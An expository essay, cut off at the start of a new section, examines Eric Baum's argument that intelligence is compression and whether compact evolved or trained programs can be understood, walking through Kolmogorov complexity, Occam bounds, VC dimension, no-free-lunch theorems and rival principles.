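# Intelligence as compression, and whether compressed programs can be understood

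## The argument and the concepts it needs

Intelligence as compression is the idea that a mind copes with new situations because it runs a short program that exploits regularities in the world instead of storing past cases one by one. The idea draws on a mathematical theory of description that Andrei Kolmogorov and others began in the 1960s, and on computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies when a rule fitted to examples will also hold for new ones. Its fullest statement is *What Is Thought?* (2004), a book by Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's one-sentence summary of the book, which says that meaning amounts to "capturing and exploiting the compact structure of the world" and that thinking is entirely a matter of meaning.

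Baum also claims that finding such programs is computationally intractable, and that the programs evolution found may be inherently hard to understand. If both claims also held for artificial neural networks, they would threaten mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. But concluding that a program is impossible to understand because it is short requires several assumptions, which are easier to judge one at a time.

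### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A short program that fits a great deal of data generalises: it gives correct answers on cases that played no part in finding it.
2. Minds are such programs, and trained neural networks may be too.
3. Finding such programs is intractable.
4. Once evolution or training has found one, nobody can feasibly shorten it further.
5. To understand a program is to have a shorter account of it, so these programs stay opaque.

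An Occam program is a program much shorter than the data it accounts for, and for that reason it is expected to predict new data. It is named after Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

Baum is not equally confident in all five. He takes premise 1 from learning theory as an established result. In the abstract of his 2004 NASA colloquium talk, *What is Thought?*, he writes that a compact program consistent with enough examples of a concept "yields generalization to new examples". Premise 2 is his own extension of the learning results to minds. He says he has "extrapolated" them to the "conjecture" that meaning comes from a compact enough program behaving effectively in the world. The abstract does not address whether this extends to trained neural networks, which is a separate empirical question.

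Baum asserts premise 3. His clearest wording is in *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2008), an extended abstract for a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, where he writes that finding Occam representations "in any interesting hypothesis space is NP-hard". A hypothesis space, or hypothesis class, is the set of candidate rules from which a learner picks one; NP-hardness is defined below. He supports this with "a wealth of experience" in learning theory, which is a pattern across many problems that people have studied rather than a theorem about minds.

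He is much more careful about opacity. The same abstract lists reasons why nobody will hand-code a program that understands, including that the codings evolution found "may inherently be hard to understand". He hedges this claim with "may", gives it one sentence, and refers to chapter 6 of the book, which consists of remarks on Occam's razor according to the chapter list on Tufts University's *COMP 150 ECP* course page.

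Premise 4 is a reconstruction. Baum doesn't write in the abstract that a program, once found, resists further shortening. But he goes from "hard to find" to "perhaps hard to understand", and the second follows from the first only if something like premise 4 is true. The definition of understanding in premise 5 is also partly a reconstruction. In the abstract, Baum defines understanding a domain as being able to produce programs rapidly for new problems that arise in it. This definition concerns domains rather than programs, and it doesn't mention length. Length comes in through his first hypothesis, that understanding "arises through Occam's Razor". Premise 5 applies this hypothesis to the program itself. If understanding the world takes a compact account of the world, then understanding a mind takes a compact account of the mind, and no one can give a more compact account of a program that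 is already as compact as anyone can make it.

### What counts as short

Here, a program is a finite string of bits that a computer can run, and its length is the number of bits in the string. More generally, the description length of anything is the number of bits needed to write it down in a code fixed beforehand.

Anyone can give a long thing a short name if they are allowed to choose the code after seeing the thing. *Occam's Razor* gives the example of this explanation: "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." The sentence is short in English, and you could shorten it further to a single made-up word. Neither version is a simple explanation, because the listener must already have the complicated idea of a witch to understand it.

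The first million binary digits of pi and a record of a million fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, look equally random. A file compressor such as zip, which looks for repetitions, could not shorten either string. Yet a program of a few hundred characters can print the digits of pi, because it needs only a formula for pi and an instruction to stop after a million digits. The coin tosses almost surely have no such short program. The best anyone can do is a program that contains the whole string and an instruction to print it, which is slightly longer than the string itself and so compresses nothing.

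Kolmogorov complexity makes the difference exact. Fix a universal computer *U*, meaning one that can run any program whatever. Then

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* print x and stop.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of the first n digits of pi is at most the number of bits needed to write down n, plus a constant for the part of the program that computes pi. This follows from a general rule in Shen's survey *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) that running a fixed computation on a string raises its complexity by at most a constant. Writing down the number one million takes 20 bits and one billion takes 30, so the bound grows by only ten bits when the string becomes a thousand times longer.

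The definition sets no limit on how long the program may run and provides no way to find it. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, for reasons related to the hardness of search.

### Changing the language

One obvious objection is that K depends on the choice of *U*. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, and someone could design a language in which a one-letter program outputs a particular sequence of a million coin flips.

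The invariance theorem, which *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) traces to Kolmogorov in 1965, takes most of the force out of this. For any two universal computers *U* and *V* there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The constant depends on the two computers and not on x. Shen explains the proof using self-extracting archives. If a friend may not have the software to open a compressed file, the sender can attach the decompression program to the front of the file, and the friend's machine runs the two together. Similarly, we can put an interpreter for *V*, written in the language of *U*, in front of the shortest *V* program for x. The result is a program for *U* that prints x. It is longer than the original by exactly the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. Swapping *U* and *V* gives the bound in the other direction,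 so c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The custom-built language has a one-letter name for the million coin flips, so its interpreter has to contain them. This makes c about a million bits here, which offsets the bits saved by the shorter program.

*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that c can be arbitrarily large, which limits the theorem's use for short strings. If the interpreter takes ten thousand bits, comparing the complexities of two eighteen-bit strings is close to meaningless, because a change of language can reverse their order. For strings of a million bits, an interpreter of that size hardly matters. The argument about minds concerns very long strings, since Baum estimates the program in human DNA at about 80 million bits. The theorem therefore supports the argument reasonably well, provided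 the argument doesn't rely on small differences in complexity.

### Most strings have no short program

The claim that coin flips "almost surely" have no short program rests on counting, and the count needs no knowledge of coins or computers. There are 2^n strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by more than k bits, one needs a program of fewer than n − k bits. The number of bit strings that short is

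1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−k) of the 2^n strings of n bits have a program shorter than n−k bits. That is fewer than one in 2^k. Equivalently, as *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* states, at least half of all strings can't be shortened by more than one bit, at least three quarters can't be shortened by more than two, and so on. For a million coin flips, the chance that some program saves more than 20 bits is below one in a million, and the chance that one saves more than a thousand bits is below one in 2^1000.

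The counting argument holds for every language and every method of compression. Shen asks readers why they should not buy a program that promises to shrink *every* sufficiently long file to 90% of its size. The program can't keep that promise because there are too few short files for each long file to have its own compressed version.

It also explains why finding a short program for a long string is significant. Strings with short programs are so rare that a string without structure would almost never have one by chance. Premise 1 builds on this, but getting from "this data has structure" to "the next data will have the same structure" requires a further argument.

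A limit on what can be proved bears on premise 4. The coin flips almost certainly have a complexity far above 100,000 bits. But Shen shows that any sound formal theory has a ceiling, at most roughly 100,000 bits for natural choices, and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. So the statement about these coin flips is almost certainly true but has no proof in ordinary arithmetic or set theory. For long strings, we usually cannot know that no shorter program exists, even when we have failed to find one.

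### Programs that also have to be fast

A short program is no use to an animal if it takes longer than the age of the universe to finish. The physicist Stephen Hsu (2009) made this point about Baum's book in *Eric Baum*, writing that "Compressible does not imply tractable". The basic laws of physics fit on a sheet of paper, yet nobody designs a jet aircraft from them. Hsu was not sure which measure in computer science accounts for both a program's length and its speed.

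Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is one that does. Write t for an allowance of steps, usually one that grows with the length of x. Then

K^t(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x within t steps.

A time limit can only rule programs out, so K^t(x) is never smaller than K(x). As the limit grows, K^t(x) falls until it reaches K(x), though there is no general way to tell when it has. For pi the two are close, since a short program computes the digits quickly. For other strings, the only short program may be extremely slow, and the shortest fast program much longer. If premise 2 is right, an evolved mind is short in the time-bounded sense.

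Unlike K, this quantity is computable. One runs every program in order of length, stops each after t steps, and notes the first that prints x. The trouble is the number of programs, which doubles with every extra bit. Baum's own example, in a passage that Palermo quotes, is a program of only 100 bits. To be sure of finding it one has to go through all the shorter ones first, which comes to about 1.3 × 10^30. (The passage as quoted has 10^33, which looks like a slip; nothing hangs on it.)

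### What "hard" means

Computer scientists judge whether a method is feasible by how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁴. For n = 100, n⁴ is a hundred million steps, which a laptop can do in about a second. Exhaustive search takes something like 2^n steps, which is about 10^30 for n = 100.

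Many problems have solutions that are quick to check but apparently slow to find. One example is scheduling exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams in the same slot. A clerk can check a finished timetable by going through each pair of exams that share a student, but finding a valid timetable seems to need search. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly in this way. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for all of them. The timetable problem is NP-hard. No fast general method for NP-hard problems is known, and few computer scientists expect one, but no one has proved that none exists.

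NP-hardness describes the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, then (on the usual assumption) every fast method fails on *some* inputs, though it could still succeed on nearly all the inputs anyone meets. Average-case hardness is the stronger property that fast methods fail on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, scheduling exams into three slots so that no two clashing exams share a slot is NP-hard, but it is easy when a coin toss decides whether each pair clashes. With a few hundred exams, there will almost certainly be four that all clash with one another and so cannot fit into three slots. A program can find those four quickly and answer "impossible".

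It is still unknown whether worst-case hardness somewhere in NP guarantees average-case hardness somewhere in NP. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a central problem in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*. They study the same question for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family of problems that contains NP, and prove that it is equivalent to a question about estimating a version of time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity in which programs can use random bits and a solver for problems in the hierarchy. The coarse task is to distinguish strings that have a short program running in t steps from strings that have no short program even when allowed some power of t steps. In the fine task, the larger allowance is only t plus an amount polynomial in the length of the string. If a fast method for the coarse task always guaranteed a fast method for the fine one,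 then a hierarchy that was easy on average would also be easy in the worst case.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that time-bounded complexity, K^t, is mildly hard to compute on average if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse, and private-key encryption and digital signatures depend on such functions existing. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial p, no fast randomised algorithm gets K^t right on more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings. If p(n) were n², an algorithm could be right on all but one in a million of the strings of length 1,000 and the problem would still count as mildly hard. As *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) points out, the average is over uniformly random strings, which by the counting argument are nearly all incompressible.

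Premise 3 is about highly structured data, of the kind an evolving animal or a network in training gets from the world. NP-hardness implies that there are some data sets on which any fast learner would fail, but not that the world's data are among them.

### Compressing data and compressing a program

Premises 3 and 4 are both about the difficulty of making something shorter, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other, because the starting points are different. In premise 3, someone has data and wants a short program that accounts for them. Premise 4 is about further compression, where someone already has the program and wants a shorter one that behaves in the same way, or nearly.

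Finding a short program for some data can be very different from shortening a program that already produces it, as the example of pi shows. Someone given the million digits without being told what they are has to find a formula for digits that look random, and may never manage it. Someone given a clumsy program for pi, with a thousand instructions that never run, can make it much shorter by deleting them, which takes no insight into pi.

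Premise 4 is trivially true in one case, when p is the shortest program for x. By definition, no shorter program prints x, and the text of p can't be compressed much either. If a much shorter program q printed that text, then "run q, and run whatever it prints" would also print x. That program would be only a fixed number of bits longer than q, so p would not be the shortest.

Premise 1, however, requires only a program much shorter than the data, not the shortest one, and nobody thinks that evolution found the shortest. In 2006, Baum wrote on a mailing list that crafting intelligence is NP-hard. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) disagreed in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*. He replied that *optimal* intelligence is NP-hard and probably uncomputable, but that evolution plainly reached better and better approximations by local search from what it already had.

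If that is how minds came about, then premise 3 is in tension with premise 4. The harder it is to find the shortest program, the less reason we have to think that evolution or training found it, and the more slack we should expect in the program they did find. Premise 4 then has to mean that the slack exists but is too hard to find. That may well be true, but it needs its own evidence, because someone with a working program can read it, run it on any input and test changes one at a time, which someone with only the data cannot do.

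## Why a short program that fits the data predicts new data

Premise 1 rests on a theorem with a very short proof. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published it in 1987, in a four-page paper called *Occam's Razor* (a different work from the one with the witch example). The paper uses a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner sees random examples, each with the right answer attached, and has to produce a rule that is probably approximately correct, or PAC for short. "Approximately correct" means that the rule is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of new cases. "Probably" means that the learner has only a small probability δ of failing to produce such a rule, since the random examples may be misleading.

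### The Occam bound

A spam filter, for example, learns from m emails, each correctly labeled spam or not spam. All emails, including new ones, arrive independently from one fixed source. Before seeing any examples, the learner chooses a finite class H of candidate rules. It then picks any rule in H that labels all m examples correctly. That rule might fit the examples by luck and still be bad, meaning that it would mislabel more than a fraction ε of new emails.

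A single bad rule labels a random email correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels all m emails correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If ε is 0.05 and m is 100, that probability is at most 0.6%.

That would be reassuring if there were only one rule. But if a million bad rules each have a 0.6% chance, some 6,000 of them will probably fit. The chance that at least one bad rule fits is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

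chance that some bad rule fits ≤ |H| (1 − ε)^m ≤ |H| e^(−εm).

Here |H| is the number of rules in the class, and the last step uses the fact that 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε). To keep the chance below δ, it is enough that

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that *every* rule in H that fits them is good. So it doesn't matter which of these rules the learner picks, or how it found that rule.

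The maximum program length determines |H|. There are 2^1001 − 1 programs of up to 1,000 bits, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 694. For an error of at most 5% (ε = 0.05) with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the learner needs 20 × (694 + 4.6), or about 14,000 examples. For programs of up to 10,000 bits, it needs about 139,000. Each extra bit of allowed length adds about 14 examples, while raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 184.

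These figures also make "much shorter than the data" precise. Each label is one bit, so 14,000 examples contain 14,000 bits of labels, and the program that accounts for them is 14 times shorter. For the bound on the error to be 1%, the program would have to be about 69 times shorter than the labels. If the program is as long as the labels, the bound allows an error of 69%, which is worse than guessing. The bound should be this weak, because a program that long could simply list the labels.

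If the 14,000 labels were coin flips, the chance that any program of up to 1,000 bits reproduced them would be below one in 2^12,999. So when a program that short does fit the labels, luck is not a plausible explanation.

The proof assumes that the new emails come from the same source as the old ones, so the bound doesn't apply if spammers change their methods. It also assumes that the learner fixes H before looking at the examples, because someone who looks first can always choose an H that contains only one rule, which fits the examples perfectly.

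### The program need not be the shortest

A fixed limit of 1,000 bits presupposes that we know roughly how long the right rule is. One could look for the shortest rule that fits instead, but for some classes that search is NP-hard. Blumer and his colleagues therefore asked for less. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, set out their definition. An Occam algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns a rule that fits all m examples and has a length of at most

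ℓ^c × m^α,

where ℓ is the length of the true rule, and c ≥ 1 and α < 1 are constants. The allowed length can grow with the data, but because α is below 1 it grows more slowly, and eventually there are enough examples for the bound to apply.

This definition allows the returned rule to be much longer than the true one. Suppose the true rule has 100 bits, c is 1 and α is one half. The algorithm may then return a rule of up to 100√m bits, and it needs about 1.9 million examples for the same 5% error and 99% confidence. With that many examples, the rule may be almost 139,000 bits long, over a thousand times longer than the true one, and it will still generalise. But a learner that searched all programs of up to 100 bits would need only about 1,500 examples.

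Good generalisation is therefore no evidence that a program, evolved or trained, is anywhere near its shortest form.

### Minimum description length

In practice there is often no short rule that fits everything, because some of the labels are wrong or the world is noisy. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, handles this with a code in two parts. Imagine sending the 14,000 spam labels to a colleague who already has the emails. You could send them one by one, at a cost of 14,000 bits. Or you could send a rule, followed by a list of the emails on which the rule is wrong. The total cost is then

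L(rule) + L(data given the rule),

where L is a length in bits, and the principle is to choose the rule that makes the total smallest. A 1,000-bit rule without errors costs 1,000 bits. A 400-bit rule with 20 errors costs about 680, because it takes about 14 bits to point to one email among 14,000. So the 400-bit rule wins, and we put the 20 errors down to noise.

We can get a guarantee of this type from the Occam bound by dividing up the permitted failure probability δ. Write the rules in a code where no codeword is the beginning of another. It is a basic fact about such codes that the numbers 2^(−|h|), added up over all rules h, come to at most 1, where |h| is the length of h in bits. If each rule gets a share δ × 2^(−|h|), the same proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all m examples satisfies

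error of h ≤ (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

We no longer need to choose a maximum length beforehand. After 14,000 examples, a 500-bit rule that fits them has an error of at most 2.5%, a 1,000-bit rule at most 5%, and a 5,000-bit rule at most 25%.

If a rule makes some mistakes on the examples, its error rates on those examples and on new cases differ by at most √((|h| ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m). This bound is much weaker than the one for a rule that makes no mistakes. For a 1,000-bit rule and 14,000 examples, it is 16 percentage points.

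Textbooks often call this weighted bound minimum description length. The philosopher of science Tom Sterkenburg warns that it is only loosely related to the methods specialists call by that name. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization* (2025), he also points out that the weights could just as well have nothing to do with length, an objection that comes up again below.

### Solomonoff's prediction bound

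Everything so far needed independent examples from a fixed source. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of program length in the 1960s, found a way to predict without them. Suppose an unknown program prints an endless sequence of bits, and the task is to guess each bit before it appears. Solomonoff's method gives every possible program a weight of 2^(−length), again using a code where no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. At each step, it predicts the bit that the programs with more total weight output next, then discards every program that got the bit wrong.

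When a prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that made the same wrong prediction, and those programs are discarded. After k mistakes, at most 2^(−k) of the weight is left. The program that prints the sequence is never discarded, and if it is ℓ bits long, its weight is 2^(−ℓ), so k is at most ℓ. If a 1,000-bit program produces the sequence, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

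Solomonoff's own theorem also covers sources with randomness. For these, the predictor assigns probabilities, and its total error is the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones over the whole infinite sequence. The expected total is at most (ln 2)/2 times the Kolmogorov complexity of the source.

This is a very strong link between short programs and prediction, but nobody can run the method. It requires knowing what every program will eventually print, including those that run for a very long time and those that never print anything, and no algorithm can work that out for all programs.

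### Infinite classes

Many useful rules contain a number that can take any value, such as "refuse the loan if the applicant's income is below t". There are infinitely many possible values of t, so ln |H| is infinite and the Occam bound gives no guarantee. But these rules can label 100 applicants with different incomes in only 101 of the 2^100 possible ways, because the labels depend only on how many incomes lie below t.

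Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that one can count labellings instead of rules. A class of rules *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules can produce every possible labelling of the set. The VC dimension of the class, named after them, is the size of the largest set it shatters. The income rules have VC dimension 1, because they can label a single applicant either way, but no value of t refuses the richer of two applicants and accepts the poorer. Straight lines that divide points on a sheet of paper into two groups have VC dimension 3.

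Once the sample is larger than the VC dimension d, the number of labellings grows roughly like m^d instead of doubling with every example. Its logarithm then grows far more slowly than m, and an argument like the one for finite classes goes through (with extra work, because the labellings depend on the sample). A version that Keinath-Esmail and Louis quote from a 1989 paper by Blumer and the same colleagues requires

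m ≥ max( (4/ε) log(2/δ), (8d/ε) log(13/ε) ),

with logarithms to base 2. For the straight lines, with the same ε and δ as before, this is about 3,900 examples.

*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) presents this as the central theorem of the field, that a class is learnable, whatever the source of the examples, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The paper also discusses a class that looks very simple but isn't learnable. It contains the curves sin(αx), one for each value of α. Although α is the only number to adjust, there are sets of inputs of every size for which some value of α produces any labelling you like. Fitting a large set may require α to thousands of decimal places, so the rule isn't short when measured in bits.

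### From learning back to compression

In 1990, Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse, that learning implies compression for many classes of rules. If such a class has a polynomial-time PAC learner, it also has an Occam algorithm. Their proof covers classes that are "closed under exception lists", which means that reversing a rule's answer on a finite list of cases gives another rule in the same class. Boolean formulas, circuits and decision trees all qualify.

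The proof gives the learner random draws from the sample itself, and the learner returns a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of the sample. A list of the rule's mistakes is then added to correct it. Suppose there are a million examples, each input takes 100 bits to write down, and the rule is wrong on one example in a thousand. The list has 1,000 entries and takes about 100,000 bits. Together, the rule and the list fit the sample perfectly, and as long as the rule is short, they take far fewer bits than the million bits of labels.

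In Board and Pitt's version, the length of the output depended on the confidence level δ. Keinath-Esmail (2023) showed in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* that this dependence is avoidable, but the other restrictions remain. Li, Tromp and Vitányi (2003) observe in *Sharpening Occam's Razor* that the converse covers only learning with polynomial running time and sample size, and that not every class is closed under exception lists.

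The converse gives Baum's argument limited support. If something learns reliably from examples, then in many cases a compressed account of those examples must exist, and an efficient algorithm can find it. But the learner may not work by compressing, and the rule it learns may not be the compressed one.

### Is it simplicity, or just a small class?

The proof of the Occam bound uses only one property of H, the number of rules it contains. Suppose I list 2^1000 programs, each a billion bits long, before seeing any data. If one of them fits 14,000 examples, it has the same guarantee as a program of 1,000 bits. Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) makes this point with an example of very long programs. Judea Pearl had already seen it in 1978, nine years before the theorem, and concluded that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

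In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann (2020) proves a result similar to the original that, read the same way, would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor", a preference for complex hypotheses. His learner considers only the most complex rules in the class, but it considers no more rules than an Occam algorithm would and needs no more examples. Herrmann argues that reasoning that supports preferring both simple and complex hypotheses can't justify either preference.

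Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the two learners are not really on a par. There may be no "most complex" rules to choose, because adding instructions that do nothing makes any program longer. More seriously, a class of rules is useful only if it contains the true rule or something close to it. Herrmann's construction has to assume that the class is full of rules similar to the true one. An Occam algorithm doesn't, because its length limit is never below the length of the true rule. If that length is unknown, one can start with very short rules and raise the limit until it is high enough.

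The same argument does not support a preference for long rules. Suppose a learner allows every rule above a certain length, to make sure the true rule is included. With 20 yes/no inputs there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules, and nearly all of them are long. The bound then requires about 14.5 million examples, although there are only about a million different inputs.

Yet Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann's main conclusion that the theorem doesn't show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They see length as a convenient way to order hypotheses, because it has a natural starting point at zero and there are few hypotheses near the start. Any other ordering with those properties would work in principle. They suggest that the remarks on Occam's razor in the 1987 paper were "decorative prose", of the sort scientists add to make a technical result sound relevant.

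I think the objection doesn't refute premise 1, but it changes what "short" can mean there. Any list fixed in advance is itself a code. If the list has 2^1000 entries, each billion-bit program on it can be identified by its position, which takes 1,000 bits to write. So the theorem needs a short description in *some* code fixed before the data came in, and that code need not be an ordinary programming language. This matters later in the argument, because a program could be short in the code that evolution or training uses but very long in any language people can read.

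Sterkenburg agrees that the theory gives no reason to prefer a single simple rule to a single complex one. But he thinks it does give a reason to prefer simple *classes* of rules, with simplicity measured by VC dimension, which doesn't depend on how anyone writes the rules down. If you want a guarantee that the rule you pick is close to the best in its class, the class has to be simple, and the simpler it is, the better the guarantee. But the theory can't establish whether the best rule in the class is any good. A class with only one rule, for example, has the best guarantee but is usually useless. So Sterkenburg advises keeping the class as simple as your knowledge of the subject allows.

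### The choice of language

The invariance theorem limits how much the length of the shortest program can differ between two universal languages, and the Occam bound converts that difference into a number of extra examples. If translating from one language to the other takes an interpreter of 10,000 bits, a learner who uses the language in which the program is longer may need about 139,000 more examples for the same 5% error. That is far too many for a learner with 14,000 examples, but negligible for one with a billion.

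Similarly, changing the language adds at most a constant number of mistakes to Solomonoff's predictions, but this holds for an observer who only predicts. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's weights to choose actions. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) reports that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible only if the measure of intelligence uses the same universal computer as the agent. It cites earlier work concluding that this dependence undermines all of AIXI's known optimality results.

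Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe a trade-off they take from the philosopher Sven Neth. Solomonoff's method is uncomputable, so actual predictions require a computable replacement. But the standard answer to the worry about language relies on the uncomputable version, so it is hard to make predictions and still use that answer.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't see dependence on language as a defect, since whether anyone can learn a class efficiently also depends on how they write it down. Their example is a family of logical formulas with a fixed number of terms. Finding one that fits the data is as hard as the exam timetable with three slots. But every formula in the family can also be written in a more permissive form. That form covers a larger class of formulas, and the learner can use a fast algorithm to find one in that class that fits the data.

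### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s seem to rule out any general advantage for short programs. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer showed that if you average over all possible true rules, giving each the same weight, every learner does only as well as random guessing on inputs it hasn't seen.

Suppose a learner has seen the labels of all but ten of the possible inputs. There are 1,024 ways to label the remaining ten yes or no, all compatible with what it has seen. Each input is yes in half of these labellings and no in the other half, so any prediction the learner makes is right half of the time, averaged over all the labellings.

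The Occam bound and the no-free-lunch theorems can't conflict, because both are proven. The bound applies when a short program fits the data. The no-free-lunch theorems assume that all possible rules are equally likely to be true, which makes the labels in effect coin flips. The chance that there is a 1,000-bit program that fits the labels of 14,000 different inputs is then below one in 2^12,999, so the bound still holds but is almost never useful.

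The disagreement is therefore about which problems occur in the real world. Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Andrew Gordon Wilson argue, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), that the uniform average has little to do with the problems people face. Almost every rule in that average is incompressible, while real data sets from very different fields turn out to be highly compressible. A single learner that prefers simple rules can then do well on all of these data sets, and does worse only on problems that rarely come up.

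I find this convincing as a description, but it relies on a fact about the world to answer the theorems and doesn't explain that fact. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite experiments in which neural networks learn simple logical functions well but do no better than chance on average over all functions, and they also ask why the data we care about are so simple.

In his 2025 paper, Sterkenburg argues that a learner who wants reliability guarantees from a very rich class of hypotheses must give up some fit for simplicity, whether or not the truth is simple. He is responding to the worry that the case for simplicity is circular because it assumes that the world is simple. He accepts that every guarantee is relative to an ordering of hypotheses that the learner brings. His argument seems right about the learner's method, but Premise 1 also requires the method to succeed, and for that the ordering has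 to suit the world reasonably well.

### A rival principle: weakness

Michael Timothy Bennett rejects the link between compression and generalisation altogether. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he proposes choosing, from the hypotheses that fit the data, the one that rules out the least. He calls this weakness and measures it by counting the statements compatible with the hypothesis. The sentence "all things are blue crabs" is short but rules out nearly everything, while a long sentence can rule out almost nothing.

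Bennett defines a hypothesis as a set of basic conditions. Its length is the number of conditions, and its weakness is the number of complete statements that contain all of them. In a small example with six possible statements, he compares two hypotheses that fit. The first has a single condition, *z*, which only two of the statements contain. The second has two conditions, *j* and *k*, and four statements contain both. Someone who chooses the weakest hypothesis rather than the shortest would therefore pick the second.

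Bennett then proves that choosing the weakest hypothesis maximises the probability of generalising from a task to a larger task that includes it. Each additional statement that a hypothesis allows, outside the situations already seen, doubles the number of larger tasks it could serve. This step assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett states this assumption and accepts that another principle may do better on particular tasks. But the assumption is close to the one behind the no-free-lunch theorems, and anyone who thinks that real tasks share a simple structure has no reason to grant it.

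Bennett also ran experiments with binary addition and multiplication. Each task consisted of 16 strings of eight bits, with four bits for the input (two numbers from 0 to 3) and four for the output. The program saw some of the 16 strings and built two hypotheses from them, the weakest and the shortest. It then had to fill in one missing bit in every string. A trial succeeded only if the program recovered all 16 strings correctly. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each setting.

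| Operation | Strings seen, out of 16 | Success with the weakest hypothesis | Success with the shortest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

In Bennett's summary, weakness generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of minimum description length. Both ends of that range come from the settings with the fewest examples. The factor of 5 comes from rates of 5% and 1%, and the factor of 1.1 from rates of 11% and 10%, a difference well within the margin of error. The results with 14 strings are more reliable, and there the weakest hypothesis succeeded two to three times as often as the shortest.

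That is a real difference, but the tasks are tiny. With 14 random examples and 99% confidence, the Occam bound allows an error of 33% even for a class that contains only one rule, so it gives no reason to expect the shortest hypothesis to do well on so little data. The experiments also measure length in one logical vocabulary, and a different vocabulary could change which hypothesis is shortest. A test of weakness against premise 1 would need tasks with thousands of examples, where the bound guarantees with high confidence that a short program that fits has a low error.

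## The theory that a mind is a compact program

The Occam bound concerns narrow tasks like sorting email. Baum applies the same reasoning to everything a mind does, which requires him to claim that the world itself has a compact underlying structure. A few regularities, such as the way solid objects move through space, hold in an enormous number of situations, so a short program that exploits them can cope with many of those situations, including new ones. For Baum, meaning is the exploitation of this structure in computation, and a mind is an evolved program that does this.

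Baum illustrates this with an unfamiliar object. A program that reasons from a list of facts about known objects can conclude nothing about it, because the list has no entry for it, but a program with a rough simulation of physics can predict from the object's shape what will happen if someone drops or turns it.

### Code reuse and modules

A small program can cover many situations only if each part does several jobs. Suppose 50 different tasks all need the same 1,000-bit routine. Writing the routine out each time takes 50,000 bits, while writing it once and calling it by a 20-bit name in each task takes 2,000 bits.

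In his NASA abstract, Baum concludes that a compact enough program must consist of interacting modules, and that these modules capture real concepts. A module here is a piece of code that other parts of the program can reuse by calling it. Baum sees the same kind of reuse in biology and in language. The computer scientist Tony Hoare (2004) explains the parallel in his review *Yes we think, but not like a machine does*. An organism uses one gene to do very different things at different stages of its development, which is called pleiotropy, much as people use one word for very different things in metaphor, such as when they talk of spending time.

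On this theory, words are labels for modules. In a passage Palermo quotes, Baum writes that the genes contain a detailed bias to learn the modules themselves, so a child has to learn only the labels and the grammar that connects them. People can call a module by its name without knowing how it works. Baum compares this to opening Microsoft Word without knowing its code.

The argument for reuse is sound, but it doesn't show that the modules match real concepts. A zip file also reuses repeated pieces, and one might be the letters "tion", which is not a concept. Baum has to assume that the most compact way to divide up the world's regularities is roughly the way people do it. That is plausible for physical objects and causes, but it doesn't follow from compactness alone.

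### The genome as source code

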